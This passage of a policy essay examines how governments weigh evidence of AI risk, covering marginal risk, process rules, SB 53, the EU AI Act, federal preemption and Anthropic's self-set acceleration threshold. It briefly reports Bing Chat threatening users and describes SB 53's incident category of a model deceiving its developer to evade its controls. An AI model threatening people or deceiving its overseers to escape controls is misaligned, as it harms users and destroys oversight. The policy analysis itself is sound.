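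That year, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, made the general argument that evidence of risk should meet a high standard before a government adopts a policy that commits it heavily. The paper argued that this evidence should concern marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. If 2% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine and 3% can do it with a chatbot, the marginal risk is one percentage point.

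Earlier cases give this position some support. The United States still bans cyclamate even though the original evidence no longer supports the ban, and Britain kept its narrow asbestos rules of 1931 for nearly forty years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that there are no past data for estimating the probability of a catastrophe caused by human-level AI. If they are right, a regulator cannot estimate p in the rule p × H > C. But a regulator who decides to wait is also assuming that p is low.

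One weakness of marginal risk is that it depends on the baseline. Suppose that each new model raises the novices' success rate by one percentage point, and that the regulator always compares a model with the one before. After ten models the rate would have risen from 2% to 12%, but the regulator would never have seen a rise of more than one point. For slow harms, measuring marginal risk also requires a comparison group of people who don't use AI, and researchers are running short of them.

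### Rules that produce evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that the people who produce the evidence skew it. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but published no report on the causes. Researchers also study what they can easily measure, so they notice a model's openly hostile remarks about a group sooner than a subtle bias in its choice of words. Technology companies also pay for much of the research. The 2024 article did not list the company ties of five of its 17 authors, among them a vice-president at Meta and founders of several AI firms.

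Undisclosed ties are a reason to read an argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong, and researchers who warn about AI have careers at stake too. The more useful part of the reply distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with its system, from process rules, which limit how the developer goes about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence.

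In the steady case, banning the product immediately paid off if the warning had more than a 7.5% chance of being true. Suppose instead that the government only requires companies to record and report exposure, at a cost of £5 million a year for ten years, and that if the product is deadly, the reports bring a ban forward by two years. The earlier ban would prevent 2,000 deaths, valued at £4 billion, but cost £300 million in more expensive replacements. Without discounting, the reporting rule is worth its £50 million cost if the warning has more than about a 1.4% chance of being true.

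That gain disappears if nobody enforces the rule or acts on the reports. The American programme for screening endocrine disruptors, also a process rule, stalled for decades. Some process rules are also much more burdensome than others. Casper and colleagues reasonably call the burden of wrongly having to register a model practically negligible, but their 15 goals also include independent risk assessments, which take skilled people and time.

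Lawyers commonly advise companies against putting dangers in writing, since a plaintiff may later read the document to a jury. A company with no duty to document a risk therefore has a reason to leave it unrecorded. In a February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions (Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), only the EU required developers to report on how their systems affected people after release, the requirement that matters most for slow harm.

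### Evidence "beyond observed harms"

Bommasani was also one of the two lead writers of the June 2025 California report, which Newsom commissioned after the veto. Bommasani and colleagues still advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, but they argued for evidence "beyond observed harms", including comparisons with past technologies. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

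One comparison is with the oil industry. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected future warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. Another is with the early internet. Computer scientists were writing about weak security in the 1970s, but in 1988 a student's program still spread to 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day. By the time governments took the problem seriously, the insecure designs were in wide use, which is a form of committed harm.

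Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco industry as their example of companies that knew more than the public and used that advantage. The companies fought stronger warnings, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on cigarette packs. Bommasani and colleagues caution that they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives or that AI will follow the same course. Many AI companies have asked for transparency and published safety plans, though it is not yet clear whether they will keep to them.

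The caution is sensible, but the comparison still holds, because even an honest company knows more about its product than a regulator does and loses money if it delays a release to study a risk.

### Size, harm and signals

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals for the most advanced AI models. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce risks. They differ in which developers and which events trigger these duties.

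| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers a duty | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | In force | Training with at least 10^25 calculations, or designation by the EU's AI Office | Size, or a judgement about the model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Use in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit | Type of use |
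| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Training with more than 10^26 calculations, and for most duties annual revenue above $500 million; then serious incidents | Size, then mostly harm |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027 | The same size limits; then serious incidents | Size, then incidents |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 | Offering such a chatbot; a user who is a child or expresses suicidal thoughts | Type of product, then a signal |
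| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | Not passed | Size of the developer; then serious incidents | Size, then incidents |

A size trigger lets a developer tell whether a rule applies before anything has gone wrong, but it is a crude guide to danger. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 calculations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes from this that SB 53 would reach only two developers, xAI and OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, since companies rarely publish these figures and Anthropic has published a plan for complying with SB 53.

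Fixed limits on training computation also become outdated. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 calculations today would take 10^25 in about 27 months, far below California's limit. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a limit on training does not count. Casper and colleagues defend such limits as the only workable stand-in until governments can assess models themselves. They are right about process rules, because a company covered by mistake only has extra paperwork, but their case would be weak for a ban.

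The EU lets its AI Office designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. The AI Act lists what the office should consider, including the model's abilities and how many people use it, and presumes wide reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. California's legislators considered a similar but slower procedure for SB 53 and dropped it.

Most incident-reporting rules require a report only after harm has occurred. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It recognises four kinds of incident, three of which require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model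 deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reports of such deception can provide an early warning, as near-miss reports do in aviation, but the regulator learns of it only if the company notices.

The EU's high-risk rules attach duties to a use because legislators expect it to be dangerous, not because of size or observed harm. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed these rules, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that the amendment did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August. The postponed rules cover schools and employers, where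 several slow harms would appear. Even in 2027, the education rules will cover systems that decide admissions or mark pupils' work, but not a chatbot that pupils use for homework.

Families, including Megan Garcia's, campaigned for SB 243, a law on chatbots and children, after children had died, but its duties apply without any new injury. A company must have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it must remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. From July 2027, companies must also tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. They don't have to report how many users they have or how long those users stay, so officials will have a count but no way to calculate a rate, as the factory inspectors did in 1898.

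The EU's written rules go further. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Its newest prohibition, in force since 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse images, harms that victims had already reported.

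### Federal moves against the states

The federal cigarette label of 1965 kept states from requiring stronger warnings. That makes it an awkward precedent for American AI law, because the federal government has spent a year trying to replace the states' AI rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, while leaving them free to enforce general laws that protect children, according to Biometric Update. A Republican's frontier AI bill died in the Utah senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

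In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a bipartisan draft bill on AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would override state laws on developing AI for three years, but not laws on using it. DLA Piper's *US Federal*, a law firm's analysis, finds that it could displace the three state laws on frontier developers and would leave laws on companion chatbots in place. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) lists among the laws to be overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, a process rule of the kind Casper and colleagues want.

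Federal law need not be weaker than state law. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July, would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). SB 53 leaves audits optional. The danger is a mild national rule that also bars states from setting stricter ones. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. The state laws still stood in early December, when Congress had not overridden any state AI law.

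The federal government has also acted before harm was observed, without any of these laws. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of software vulnerabilities in April 2026, officials considered requiring safety checks before release. CSIS reports that a June executive order made such checks voluntary, but that on 12 June the government used its export powers to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The government acted on what a model could do and did not have to show that an attack had taken place.

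### Thresholds that companies set

Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In a typical framework, the company promises to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain ability. SB 53 gives these promises some legal force, since a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, but each company still sets the threshold that triggers its safeguards.

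A company's own safety threshold can be stricter than the law. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without waiting for evidence of danger, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which would leave regulators less time to act on any warning sign. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects such acceleration. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

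Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help with the research probably accounted for most of the speedup. In a separate review, METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

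If the threshold counted only observed acceleration, the company could dispute whether METR had measured the right thing, since well-specified tasks are the easiest to measure and progress on vaguer ones may be slower. Because expected acceleration is enough to meet the threshold, that argument doesn't settle whether it has been met. Judge Wright read the word "endanger" in much the same way in 1976. But the company decides what it expects, and a company selling shares has a reason to predict rapid progress as well as a reason to play down the danger.

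Outsiders cannot properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers accelerate too, which is plausible and a better reason than the tobacco companies had for keeping their files closed. To get around this problem, Casper and colleagues propose giving the public a redacted document and a government body the full version.

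### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. The law would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

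David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by writing rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic could pay for evaluators more easily than a new rival.

Two things count against the waiting period. It would most burden whichever company has the strongest model, which in late 2026 is often Anthropic. And companies have so far mostly used their influence to make the rules lighter. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they passed, although Illinois kept it in a bill it approved in 2026. New York also removed protection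 for whistleblowers, who helped make some of the tobacco files public.

The proposals could be right even if Anthropic would gain from them. DuPont expected to sell the replacements for CFCs, and the limits on CFCs were still worth adopting.

### Fifty deaths from a single incident

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in "a single incident". Mesothelioma, which is mostly caused by asbestos, killed about 2,500 people a year in Britain at its peak, but those deaths came from many thousands of separate exposures over decades. Leaded petrol lowered Americans' IQs by hundreds of millions of points in total but destroyed no property. A rule using this kind of definition would not have required the asbestos or leaded petrol industries to assess these harms.

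Other states' frontier model laws use similar definitions. They cover biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by a model with little human control, and loss of control over the model. The EU's code adds large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, so it comes closer to covering slow harms such as a narrowing of opinion. But a developer must notice an effect before reporting it, and a one-point shift in public opinion would be hard for anyone to notice.

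Size limits also miss slow harm because a companion chatbot needs no exceptional computing power, and a young company can reach millions of teenagers without earning $500 million a year. Character Technologies, which Garcia sued, went bankrupt without coming near that figure. The harm it was accused of depended on how many children used its product and for how long, and no frontier law measures either.

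The EU's Digital Services Act bases its strictest duties on the number of people exposed, without requiring evidence of harm. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their effects on children and on users' mental wellbeing every year, and must give approved researchers access to data. The Act covers chatbots only as far as they work as search engines or platforms, and the companies write the assessments themselves, subject to an outside audit.

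A 90-day waiting period like Amodei's would not help much either, because a loss of skill that takes two years to appear would not show up in that time. The period would be long enough to test for sudden dangers, since the UK AI Security Institute needed four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills. It would also be long enough to repeat the four-week study of loneliness or the eight-week study of persuasion.

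Lawmakers could fairly answer that they wrote the frontier laws for sudden catastrophes, which leave no time to respond, and that schools, employers and consumer agencies can deal with gradual harm with their existing powers. Those bodies would need evidence to act, and the companies hold most of the records that could provide it.
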